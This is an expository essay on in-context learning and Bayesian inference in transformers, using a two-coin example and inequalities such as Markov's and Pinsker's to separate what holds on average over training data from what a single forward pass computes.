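# Bayesian behaviour in transformers: what holds on average over training data and what a single forward pass computes

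## What does it mean to say that a transformer behaves like a Bayesian?

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and most large language models are transformers. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until these probabilities fit a large body of example sequences. After training, the weights stay fixed. A forward pass is one run of the network with fixed weights, from an input sequence to the probabilities for the next token. The context is all the input the network has when it makes a prediction.

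In-context learning is when examples in the context change a network's predictions without changing its weights. If the context contains three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, a language model will often supply the French for the fourth.

One explanation treats in-context learning as statistical inference. The data depend on an unobserved fact, called the latent variable (here, that the task is translation into French). The context is evidence about that fact, and the network makes the predictions that would follow from weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues introduced this reading in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which modelled training text as a mixture of hidden concepts and a prompt as evidence about which concept produced it. The paper's guarantees hold in the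 limit, for an artificial source of text. Researchers now apply "Bayesian" to transformers much more widely, and not always with the same meaning.

### Two coins

Suppose each sequence of tosses comes from a single coin. Half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, and half from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. A predictor sees the tosses but not which coin produced them, so the coin is the latent variable. The prior is the distribution over the latent variable before the predictor sees any tosses, and here it gives each coin probability 0.5.

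The first toss comes up heads. Bayes' rule weights each coin by how probable it made that toss:

$$P(\text{0.8 coin} \mid \text{head}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

This is the posterior, the distribution over the latent variable after taking the context into account. To predict the next toss, average the two coins' predictions with the posterior as weights:

$$P(\text{head next} \mid \text{head}) = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

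The result is the posterior predictive. More generally, after $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the odds on the 0.8 coin are $4^{h-t}$ to 1, so a head and a tail cancel and the order of the flips doesn't matter.

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to what happened. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.68 has a log loss of 0.56 bits if the toss is heads and 1.64 bits if it is tails. KL divergence is the extra log loss expected from using one distribution when another is correct. After one head, when the correct probability of heads is 0.68, predicting 0.5 adds 0.096 bits on average. Predicting 0.8, as if the first toss had shown for certain which coin it was, adds 0.058 bits.

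Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a small transformer, with two layers and about 117,000 weights, on 1.28 million sequences from this source. On 4,096 fresh sequences its predictions differed from the posterior predictive by an average KL divergence of about 0.0000095 bits. They also trained a network of the same size on coins of every possible bias, all equally likely. For that prior the correct probability of heads is $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$. After one head this is 0.667, almost the same as for the two coins, but after ten heads it is 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the two coins. On the same two-coin sequences of 256 predictions each, the network trained on two coins had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the network trained on all biases. For the two exact Bayesian predictors the difference was 2.290 bits. So each network had learned the prior of its own training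 data, to within the precision of the measurement.

### Three claims under one word

It is natural to call such a network Bayesian, and the word could then stand for any of three claims.

The population account explains Bayesian behaviour as a result of minimising expected loss over the training distribution. The posterior predictive has the lowest expected log loss of any predictor, so training on prediction pushes a network towards it.

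A forward-pass account is a claim about what one trained network with fixed weights does on an individual context. In the weaker version, output match, the network's output equals the posterior predictive on each context, for example 0.68 after a head and 0.5 after a head and a tail. In the stronger version, internal computation, the network's internal states encode the posterior, change with evidence as Bayes' rule requires, and determine the output.

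The population account can hold while output match fails. Suppose a network can read only the most recent toss. If it is trained on the two coins until its loss can fall no further, it will give heads a probability of 0.68 after a head and 0.32 after a tail, which are the best possible predictions from that toss alone.

| Tosses so far | Posterior for the 0.8 coin | Posterior predictive for heads | Prediction from the last toss alone |
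|---|---|---|---|
| head | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| head, head | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| head, tail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| nine tails, then a head | 0.00002 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The theorem about expected loss still holds. The posterior predictive minimises expected loss over all predictors, but this network cannot express it. As a result, the network loses 0.90 bits a toss in a long sequence, while the Bayesian predictor's loss falls to 0.72. Yet the network is perfectly calibrated, since heads follow 68% of the time when it gives heads a probability of 0.68. It would therefore pass a check of calibration alone, even though its prediction after nine tails and a head is wildly wrong.

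Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, found a gap of this kind in networks they trained. In one task, each sequence has a new hidden one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The context reveals pairs one at a time, and the partner of a new input is equally likely to be any output not yet taken. After ten pairs, ten candidates remain, so the entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) is $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. They trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons, which are feed-forward networks without attention, at matching sizes and on the same loss. On average, the entropy of the transformer's predictions was off by 0.007 bits and that of the perceptron's by 1.85 bits, even though the perceptron received the entire context as input.

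A wrong entropy shows that the distribution is wrong, but a correct entropy doesn't show that it is right. For example, giving heads a probability of 0.32 instead of 0.68 leaves the entropy unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues remark that their theorem about the minimiser holds for any architecture, so it covers both the perceptron and the transformer. They also acknowledge that a better design without attention might narrow the gap. That would matter for comparing architectures, but one network that fails to reach the minimiser is enough to show that the theorem doesn't guarantee reaching it.

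A network's outputs can match the Bayesian answer even when its internal computation isn't Bayesian. For example, a network could store a table of the correct probabilities for all 2,047 possible contexts of ten or fewer coin tosses, and only look up the entry for its context. Its output would always be right, but it wouldn't carry a posterior from one toss to the next or use the entry for head-head to compute the one for head-head-tail.

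With only two coins, anyone can calculate the posterior from a prediction $p$ as $(p - 0.2)/0.6$, so a prediction of 0.68 gives a posterior of 0.8. This works for the lookup table's predictions too. Being able to read a posterior off a network is therefore not enough to show that the network computes it internally. The requirements about updating and about determining the output must also be met.

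If the source also includes a fair coin, the posterior over coins can no longer be worked out from the prediction. A prediction of 0.5 might come from near-certainty that the coin is fair, or from an even split between the other two coins. The two cases give different predictions only after the next toss. If it lands heads, near-certainty still gives a 0.5 chance of heads on the following toss, while the even split gives 0.68.

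Different posteriors can give the same predictions. To find the posterior that a network's behaviour implies, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, sample many continuations of a sequence from the network's own predictions and record the share of ones in each completed sequence. The distribution of those shares is the implied posterior. They tested this on a transformer trained on coins of every bias. With a context of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the distribution closely tracked the exact posterior, and with an empty context it tracked the prior. They conclude that the network encodes the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.

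That conclusion is justified if it concerns behaviour. The method tests output match more strictly than the usual comparison, because it covers long chains of predictions rather than one prediction at a time. But it uses only outputs, so a large enough lookup table would also pass, and passing does not show what the transformer computes internally.

A network could also give the posterior predictive on every context for reasons unrelated to training, for example if someone set its weights by hand.

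Papers still move too quickly from one claim to the next. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the Bayesian predictor minimises expected log loss over the population, then describes the transformer as approximating the posterior predictive directly in its forward pass. The second claim follows from the first only with a premise about what training achieved. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) takes the same step for a "well-trained" transformer, so whether the step is justified depends largely on what "well-trained" means. If it means that the network's loss is close to the minimum, the network does approximately agree with the Bayesian predictor on typical contexts, but a long training run alone doesn't guarantee this.

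The same paper compares this Bayesian view with an algorithmic one, in which the network runs a procedure such as gradient descent or ridge regression on the examples in its context. The two views need not conflict about outputs. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty gives exactly the mean prediction of a Bayesian with a Gaussian prior over the regression weights, so one network could fit both descriptions. Any conflict would have to be about internal computation. Feder and Urbanke, whose coin network matches so closely, caution that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

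### A posterior over weights is a different thing

Some researchers make a fourth claim, often under the same name, that ordinary training approximates Bayesian inference over a neural network's weights. This kind of inference treats the weights as the unknown quantity. One starts with a prior over them, conditions on the training data and makes predictions by averaging over many settings of the weights.

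The posterior in the coin example is over two possibilities, not over the network's weights. It moves from 0.5 to 0.8 when a head arrives in the context, while the 117,000 weights stay fixed. Agarwal and colleagues claim that the trained network implements the posterior predictive over latent task variables, which is a statement about the function from inputs to outputs. They say explicitly that they are not claiming a posterior over weights.

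Either kind of posterior can exist without the other. Plain gradient descent may end at one setting of the weights that gives the right answer on every context, with no representation of uncertainty about those weights. Conversely, one could compute an exact posterior over the weights of the network that reads only the last toss and average its predictions over that posterior, but every network in the average would still ignore the nine tails.

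Wurgaft and colleagues describe an intermediate case in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), where they model the course of training itself as a posterior update. The hypotheses are whole predictors, each itself Bayesian, and the prior over them reflects how readily training arrives at each. Since gradient descent uses data less efficiently than Bayes' rule would, they count $N$ training updates as only $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ updates of an ideal learner, with $\alpha$ taken from the power law by which loss falls during training. The model therefore has two layers of inference. The upper layer takes place over training and concerns which predictor the network becomes, so evidence for it is not evidence that a forward pass updates anything.

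### Two meanings of "in expectation"

Feder and Urbanke's figure of 0.0000095 bits is an average, as is almost every number that researchers offer as evidence of Bayesian behaviour. It matters what each average is taken over. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) uses two different averages.

One is an average over contexts drawn from a distribution, typically the training distribution. Chlon and colleagues show that if the data come from the Bayesian source, a network's expected extra log loss over a sequence is the sum of its expected KL divergences from the posterior predictive at each step. A KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different contexts cannot cancel, and a small average means that large errors are rare, though there may still be some. For example, a network might give heads a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5 after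 exactly five heads followed by five tails. That context occurs in about one in ten thousand sequences, so the error would add less than 0.0001 bits to the average loss on the eleventh toss.

The other average keeps the observations fixed and varies their order. For coin flips, the correct prediction does not depend on order, but a transformer's prediction may. Suppose a network gives heads a probability of 0.6 after tail-head and 0.4 after head-tail. The correct prediction is 0.5 in both cases, which is also the average of the network's two predictions. Chlon and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the correct prediction, averaged over orderings, equals the divergence of the averaged prediction plus a remainder that is never negative. Here the first term is zero and the remainder is 0.029 bits.

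These averages support different conclusions because one is taken over losses and the other over predictions. A low average loss over contexts is evidence about single forward passes, though only typical ones. A correct prediction after averaging over orderings is evidence about the procedure of running the network several times and pooling the results, and every single run could still be wrong. In the example, the errors cancel in the pooled prediction but would still raise the average loss over contexts. Head-tail and tail-head together make up 32% of two-toss contexts, so the network's average loss at the third toss would be about 0.009 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's.

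## Why does training on prediction favour Bayesian answers on average?

It takes only a few lines to prove that no predictor has a lower expected log loss than the posterior predictive.

### Splitting the loss in two

Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the true probability that token $x$ follows context $c$ in the training distribution, and let $q(x \mid c)$ be the probability that a predictor gives it. When the context is $c$, the predictor's expected log loss is

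$$-\sum_x p(x \mid c)\log q(x \mid c)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_x p(x \mid c)\log p(x \mid c)$ splits this into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x \mid c)\log p(x \mid c)}_{\text{entropy of } p} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x \mid c)\log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}}_{\text{KL divergence of } q \text{ from } p}$$

The entropy does not depend on $q$. It is the loss that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The KL divergence can never be negative, because $\ln z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$, with equality only at $z = 1$. Setting $z = q/p$ and summing over the tokens that can occur gives

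$$\sum_x p \ln\frac{q}{p} \;\le\; \sum_x p\left(\frac{q}{p} - 1\right) = \sum_x q - \sum_x p \;\le\; 0$$

The left-hand side is minus the KL divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only if $q$ matches $p$ on every token. Averaging over contexts, we get

$$\text{expected log loss} = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{entropy}\big] + \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{KL divergence}\big]$$

A predictor can reduce only the second term, and it brings that term to zero by matching $p$ on every context with positive probability. Contexts that never occur have no weight in the average, so the result does not constrain the predictor's output on them.

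Nothing so far involves a latent variable. Bayes' rule comes in with the question of what $p(x \mid c)$ is. If a latent variable $z$ generated the data, then

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(x \mid z, c)$$

and $p(z \mid c)$ is the posterior. The true conditional probability is therefore the posterior predictive, and any predictor that minimises expected log loss has to give it. In the two-coin example, the entropy after one head is 0.904 bits, so no predictor can average less than that on the second toss. Predicting 0.5 costs exactly 1 bit, which is where the excess of 0.096 bits comes from.

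### Counting is enough

Take 1,000 sequences from the two coins, and suppose that every outcome turns up exactly as often as its probability implies.

| Source | Sequences | Begin with heads | Begin with two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 coin | 500 | 400 | 320 |
| 0.2 coin | 500 | 100 | 20 |
| Both | 1,000 | 500 | 340 |

Someone who has never heard of the two coins sees only the bottom row. They count 500 sequences that begin with heads, notice that 340 of those continue with heads, and predict 340/500 = 0.68. That is the posterior predictive, and nobody has computed a posterior. (In a real sample of this size, the figure would typically be off by about 0.02.)

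The data still contain the posterior. Of the 500 sequences that begin with heads, 400 came from the 0.8 coin, a share of 0.8. Looking only at these sequences changes the mix of coins from one-to-one to four-to-one, as Bayes' rule requires. For this reason, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes training samples as "implicitly filtered" by Bayes' rule. The paper is about meta-learning, in which a system learns how to pick up new tasks by training on many related ones. The source draws a task, then draws data from it, and the learner sees only the data. Given the part of a sequence the learner has already seen, the next observation is a draw from the posterior predictive distribution.

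A table of counts works only for contexts that appear often. A particular sequence of ten heads and ten tails has a probability of about one in 90 million, so it would almost certainly be missing from the 1.28 million training sequences that Feder and Urbanke used. Yet their network was accurate on new sequences much longer than 20 flips, so it must have applied what it learned from some contexts to others. It might do so by tracking the number of heads minus the number of tails, by updating the odds that the 0.8 coin was used, or by some procedure that nobody has thought of. If these methods give the same probabilities, they have the same log loss on every sequence, so the loss cannot favour one over another, and the theorem does not specify which one a network uses.

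The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the computational level, which is the problem a system solves and its ideal solution, from the algorithmic level, which is the procedure by which the system approximates that solution. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to language models and argues that the training objective is a good place to start, since it is the one thing about these systems that people understand well. The objective can also help to predict errors. The paper reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, a number that is less common in text. An exact Bayesian with the list in view would get both right, so predicting this error also requires assuming that the model extracts the evidence imperfectly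 and favours common answers.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof averages over the entire training distribution, which in effect assumes unlimited data. A real training run uses a finite sample. A network that can fit anything would minimise its loss on that sample by reproducing the sample's own frequencies, so it would assign probability 1 to whatever followed a context that appeared only once. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, point out that large models commonly pass over their data only once. Each batch is then new to the network, so training is more like fitting the distribution than fitting a fixed dataset.

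The network must also be able to represent the function. The network in the previous section that reads only the last toss can't. Müller and colleagues found a less obvious case in a kind of transformer designed to learn from unordered examples. It has no information about position, and its attention layers take weighted averages, so ten identical examples produce the same average as one. They trained it on coins with 99 possible biases, from 0.01 to 0.99, and then gave it only heads. The correct probability of another head rises from 0.66 after one head to 0.91 after ten, but the network's prediction stayed the same however many heads it received, and no amount of training on log loss would have changed that.

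Even when some setting of the weights would give the right function, the optimiser has to find that setting. Ortega and colleagues assume that training reaches the minimum, which they call "a very strong assumption." Whether it holds depends on the architecture, the optimiser and how many different situations the task requires the network to tell apart. Large language models can fall short of the Bayesian answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models from several families do not update accurately in either of its two test environments when they answer without reasoning first.

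The last condition is the choice of log loss. Suppose the network had to predict the toss after a head as a number, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and training minimised the absolute error. The best prediction would be 1, because heads is more likely. Squared error would give 0.68 again, but for a quantity such as a temperature it would give only the mean of the posterior predictive, not its spread. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior predictive whatever the loss, and the loss determines which feature of that distribution the network is trained to output.

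Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, replace the ideal conditions on data and network size with finite quantities. They study regression tasks under squared loss, using a simplified transformer that gives every example in the context equal weight. The expected error again splits in two. One part, the posterior variance, is uncertainty about the task that no network can remove. The other, the Bayes gap, measures how far the network is from the Bayesian prediction. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove that the average gap is at most of order

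$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training prompts, $p$ the number of examples in each, $m$ the number of features the network learns, $d$ the effective dimension of an example and $\alpha$ a measure of smoothness. More features allow a closer approximation, which shrinks the first term, but they need more data to fit, which raises the second. Longer prompts do not shrink the last term, because each prompt comes from a single task and a network trained on few prompts is therefore trained on few tasks, however long the prompts are. The bound still assumes that training finds the best weights for its sample, and it limits an average over prompts, as the theorem does.

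### Learning in context without being trained to

A language model can learn from examples in a prompt without being trained specifically to do so. The population account explains why this can happen. When training data come from a mixture of sources, predicting well includes working out which source the text came from.

The benefit is easy to calculate. The probability that a mixture gives to a sequence is at least the prior probability of the true source times the probability which that source gives to the sequence. Taking logarithms,

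$$-\log p(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\le\; -\log p(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid z) + \log\frac{1}{p(z)}$$

For two equally likely coins, the last term is 1 bit. So the Bayesian predictor, which has to infer the coin from the tosses, loses at most 1 bit more over a sequence than a predictor that knows the coin from the start. A predictor that ignores the tosses and always gives 0.5 loses 0.278 bits more per toss on average, or 71 bits over 256 tosses. Log loss therefore strongly favours adapting to the context, even though the training procedure doesn't explicitly require it.

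Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM, a network that carries a memory state from one observation to the next, on ten-toss sequences from coins of unknown bias. They then fixed the weights and plotted the network's memory states in two dimensions. Judged by eye, the states formed a lattice much like that of a machine that counts heads and tails, where head-tail and tail-head lead to the same point. They caution that the training objective doesn't force a network to learn the most economical set of states, and that training from different random starting weights can produce different states.

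The coin data come already divided into sequences, each with its own latent variable. Ortega and colleagues argue that a learner given a single endless stream can end up in the same position. A learner with finite memory must eventually return to some memory state repeatedly. Each time, the source may be in a different situation, and the learner can't tell which. The observations that follow are then like a new sequence from an unknown coin, and the first few are evidence about which situation the source is in. The argument covers learners and sources with finitely many states, so it suggests but doesn't prove that the same happens with real text.

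*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* applies the idea to data that more closely resembles documents. The source draws a concept from a prior, and the concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. For example, the concept for biographies might make the text tend to move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation.

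Xie and colleagues assume that the language model fits this source exactly. They therefore take the conclusion of the theorem about expected loss as a premise, and they prove results about the source, not about any particular network. They address a problem with prompts, which string together independent examples, such as "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", in a way that typical documents don't. In a biography, an occupation is more likely than another person's name to follow "German". Prompts are thus improbable under the training distribution, and conditioning on one might point to the wrong concept.

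They rule this out under five assumptions:

- Only certain hidden states emit the delimiter, the token (such as a line break) that separates examples, and they emit nothing else.
- Delimiters are not much likelier under one concept than another, so they carry little evidence about the concept.
- The start of each example resembles what would follow a delimiter in training. The permitted difference is a quarter of the gap in probability between the best answer and the runner-up.
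- The prompt's concept is one of the training concepts.
- Under that concept, every transition between hidden states has positive probability and every token can occur, and the prior covers all the concepts.

The theorem also requires the prompt's concept to be distinguishable from the others. An example's evidence against a wrong concept is a sum of KL divergences over the example's tokens, and this sum must exceed a fixed error caused by the unnatural joins between examples. If it does, the weight of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples are added. In the limit of infinitely many examples, the model's most likely answer is the most likely answer under the prompt's concept. The theorem does not guarantee that answer's probability or provide a figure for a prompt with, for example, five examples. When some concepts are too similar to tell apart, a version of the result still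 holds, with a remaining error that falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of each example.

The experiments relax the assumption of an exact fit. Xie and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on about ten million tokens from a source with five concepts. Both learned in context, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When they trained a transformer on a single concept, more examples didn't help, as expected if in-context learning consists of working out which concept the prompt comes from. In-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts that were absent from training.

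Other results from the same experiments fit the population account less neatly. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers of 12 and 16 layers both had a loss of 1.33 on held-out documents, and their accuracies on prompts were 81% and 85%, a difference within the margins of error. An LSTM with a slightly higher loss of 1.35 reached 96%. Training minimises loss on documents, and prompts are so unlike documents that the networks with the lower loss were not more accurate on prompts.

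### Predicting how a network will generalise

If a network approximates the posterior predictive, we should be able to calculate how it will respond to data unlike anything in its training. Müller and colleagues tested this with small transformers. They generated each dataset from a function drawn at random from a large finite set, so they could compute the exact posterior. They trained the network to predict the value at a new point from up to 100 noisy examples.

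One network trained only on step functions made smooth predictions, because the examples leave some doubt about where the step is, and averaging over many possible steps gives a gradual rise. Another was trained on sine curves of a single frequency, shifted left or right by different amounts. Given a sine curve of another frequency, it predicted a nearly flat line, because no shift fits well and the shifted curves cancel out when averaged. A third, trained on a mix of sine curves and straight lines, could predict a gently sloping sine curve, which is what averaging a sine curve and a line gives. No single function in its training had that shape, and earlier work by Yadlowsky and colleagues had suggested that such models could not predict it.

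In all three cases the network's predictions stayed close to the exact posterior predictive. This is better evidence than a good fit to familiar data, since a network that copied the nearest function from its training would have made different predictions.

The network did not always match the exact posterior, however. Given more examples from a sloping sine curve, the posterior came to favour a single function and its predictions got worse. The network kept predicting a sloping sine curve, which departed from the Bayesian answer but happened to fit the data. As the slope grew, the eight best networks all overestimated the wave's height relative to the posterior. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a bias of the architecture.

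A network can also predict badly because it follows the posterior. Suppose a Bayesian predictor allows for only two coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.3 and 0.6, and the real coin is fair. After a few tosses, its average prediction is close to 0.5. As tosses accumulate, it becomes more confident that the probability is 0.6, because a fair coin's tosses are more probable under 0.6 than under 0.3, and its prediction becomes less accurate as it moves to 0.6.

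As Müller and colleagues moved the data further from what the training source was likely to produce, the network stopped tracking the posterior and instead predicted the value of the nearest example. The posterior was still well defined, because the source could still have produced the data. The decomposition of the loss suggests that this happened because such contexts are so rare that errors on them add almost nothing to the average. If a context has zero probability, even ideal training doesn't determine the answer. Müller and colleagues also trained 100 small feed-forward networks to output 0 for an input of 0 and 1 for an input of 1. The networks gave the same outputs for those two inputs but different outputs in between, depending on the random seed.

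### Why different architectures make similar predictions

The predictor that minimises expected loss depends only on the training distribution, so two networks of different designs that both come close to it on typical text must also be close to each other. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found this kind of similarity between transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They compared over 1,400 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. During training, every model's predicted probabilities came to follow the frequencies of short word sequences, and then of longer ones.

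The theorem concerns only the end of this path. But the same proof applies to a predictor that uses only the last few words, whose best prediction for each possible next word is the frequency with which it follows them. A network that gradually learns to use more of its context would then match these frequencies along the way. The theorem doesn't explain why networks learn in that order, which is a question about optimisation. Michaelov and colleagues also found that three simple quantities account for up to 98% of the variance in the models' word-level behaviour: a word's frequency, its probability given the preceding few words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. So some of the agreement might come from shared shortcuts rather than closeness to the optimum.

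*The Randomness Floor* (2026) found that architectures can differ in how far their token distributions depart from randomness. On neutral prompts, three families of transformer had nearly identical averages, between 0.295 and 0.300, despite different training data, while Mamba2 averaged 0.620. Such a large gap would be surprising if the training text alone determined these values, although test prompts may also be far from typical text.

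Agarwal and colleagues compared architectures on identical data. Each sequence listed 16 pairs of symbols, and the network then had to give the partners of three of the symbols. The optimal answer was the same for every network because the partners appeared in the context. The transformer got every answer right, Mamba got 97.8% right, and the LSTM got 0.5% right, which is no better than chance.

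## How much does a low average loss say about one prediction?

A few short inequalities show how closely a network with a low average loss must match the posterior predictive, and on how many contexts.

### How many contexts can be badly wrong

Let $D(c)$ be the KL divergence, in bits, of the network's prediction from the posterior predictive on context $c$. Its average over the training distribution, $\varepsilon$, is the network's expected log loss above the minimum. Contexts where $D(c)$ is at least $a$ contribute at least $a$ times their total probability to this average, and the other contexts cannot lower it. So

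$$P\big(D(c) \ge a\big) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{a}$$

By Markov's inequality, if the average divergence is 0.001 bits, at most 1% of contexts can have a divergence of 0.1 bits or more. No stronger claim follows from the average alone, because a network with zero divergence on 99% of contexts and 0.1 bits on the other 1% also averages 0.001 bits.

For the same average loss, rarer errors can be larger. Suppose that on one context in 10,000 the next token is certain, but the network gives it a probability of only 1/32. The loss on that context is 5 bits, which adds 0.0005 bits to the average, half of a 0.001-bit average loss. A test on 1,000 random contexts would miss every such error about 90% of the time.

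The coin network that Feder and Urbanke trained has an average error of 0.0000095 bits, so at most one in about 10,500 of its predictions can be off by 0.1 bits or more. That bound still allows one such error in every 41 sequences of 256 predictions. Averaging over positions can also hide a systematic fault. If 256 positions count equally, an average error of 0.001 bits is compatible with an error of 0.256 bits on every context of one particular length.

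Markov's inequality limits the total probability of contexts with large errors, but it doesn't show which contexts those are. They aren't necessarily the rarest ones, since the coin network is accurate even on long sequences that weren't in its training data.

### From bits to probabilities

Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence into a limit on errors in probability. If the divergence on a context is $D$ bits, the network's probability for any event differs from the correct one by at most

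$$\sqrt{\frac{D \ln 2}{2}}$$

In the two-coin example, predicting 0.5 after one head instead of 0.68 adds 0.096 bits to the expected loss. The inequality then limits the error to at most 0.182. The actual error is 0.18, so the limit can be nearly exact. The table combines this limit with Markov's inequality for a network whose average divergence is 0.001 bits.

| Divergence on a context | Largest possible error in a probability | Share of contexts that can have at least this divergence |
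|---|---|---|
| 0.001 bits | 0.019 | 100% |
| 0.01 bits | 0.059 | 10% |
| 0.1 bits | 0.19 | 1% |
| 1 bit | 0.59 | 0.1% |
| 5 bits | no limit | 0.02% |

So an average that looks tiny gives a fairly loose guarantee about a single prediction, namely that on 99% of contexts every probability is within 0.19 of the correct one.

A small absolute error can also be a large relative one. If an event has a probability of 0.001 and the network gives it 0.0000001, the divergence is only about 0.012 bits, although the network has made the event 10,000 times too improbable. Divergence also adds up over a long text, so an average of 0.001 bits per token becomes 1 bit over a response of 1,000 tokens. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the share of whole responses a model makes at least $N$ times too improbable is at most the divergence in natural units divided by $\ln(N/e)$.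 This limit is similar to Markov's inequality, which doesn't apply directly because the logarithm of the ratio can be negative. For 1 bit and $N = 100$, up to 19% of responses could be at least 100 times too improbable.

This matters to anyone who samples many answers and keeps the best one, because the model may rarely produce a good answer. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, the average divergence kept falling, but this measure of the tail sometimes got worse. Testing can't always reveal the problem. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) shows that models may differ greatly on the same measure even when they can't be distinguished using finite samples.

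### When the distribution of contexts changes

Suppose the contexts now come from a new distribution $P'$ instead of the training distribution $P$. The network's expected divergence becomes

$$\sum_c P'(c)\,D(c) \;=\; \sum_c P(c)\,\frac{P'(c)}{P(c)}\,D(c) \;\le\; C\varepsilon$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio of new to old probability. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) builds on the same identity, in which the new average is the old one with each context's loss multiplied by its ratio.

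For example, suppose tax questions make up 1% of the training contexts, and an accountancy firm uses the network for nothing else. Each of those contexts is now 100 times as probable, so $C = 100$, and an average divergence of 0.001 bits can rise to 0.1 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the limit on the average error in a probability rises from 0.019 to 0.19. The divergence reaches 0.1 bits only if all of the network's error was on tax questions, and it stays at 0.001 bits if the error was spread evenly. The bound has to allow for the worst case because the training loss doesn't show where the errors are.

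The ratio can grow quickly with context length. If the network trained on the two coins is tested on a fair coin, a sequence of 20 tosses with ten heads is 87 times as probable as it was in training. For 100 tosses with 50 heads, the ratio is about five billion, which makes the bound useless. Such large ratios might be rare, however, and *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) finds that whether a low risk carries over depends crucially on the tail of the ratio's distribution.

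When the frequencies of the sources change, the best prediction changes too, but $D(c)$ still measures the distance from the old best prediction. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, compare the network with the Bayesian predictor for the new prior. Let $\eta$ be the network's excess log loss over a whole sequence, and suppose no source is more than $C$ times as probable as before. Then the extra squared error, summed over the sequence, is at most of order $\log C + C\eta$. The $\log C$ term arises because the network learned the old prior. For $C = 100$ it is 6.6 bits, however long the sequence is.

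Li and Teng also show how badly a network can do on one rare source. Suppose a source always produces the same string of bits, and the opening of that string has a probability of one in a million under the training distribution. Now suppose a predictor matches the exact Bayesian predictor except that, after that opening, it gives 0.5 for each of the next 1,000 bits of the string. Each changed prediction adds at most 1 bit of loss in a context that occurs at most once in a million sequences, so together they add at most 0.001 bits to the average loss per sequence. On that source, though, the predictor always does no better than chance for 1,000 bits in a row.

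The excess error on a source with prior weight $w$ can be of order $\eta/w$, and provably no bound of a smaller order is possible. Averaged over sources according to the training prior, the excess is at most $0.69\eta$. A network can therefore have an excellent average score and fail completely on a rare task. One remedy is to train on the rare task more often. If a group of tasks makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data, the term that depends on $\eta$ is of order $\eta/\lambda$, so raising $\lambda$ from 0.01% to 5% reduces it from $10{,}000\eta$ to $20\eta$.

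If a context never occurs in training, the ratio is infinite and there is no limit on the error. A Bayesian answer may not exist either, because Bayes' rule is undefined when the evidence has zero probability. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) points out that familiar words can form an unseen context. In Indian English, "revert" can mean "reply", but a model may have seen the word mainly in code, where it means "undo". If the training distribution never pairs "revert" with the task of replying, an exact Bayesian who sees the word will either rule out that task, however many examples follow, or have no posterior at all.

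### Why networks with the same loss can disagree

Two networks could each make exact predictions except on one context in 10,000, a different context for each network, where the prediction is 5 bits off. They would have the same average loss but disagree on both contexts. Further training would do little to correct either error because each context accounts for so few of the training examples, and there are no examples to correct an error on a context that never appears in training.

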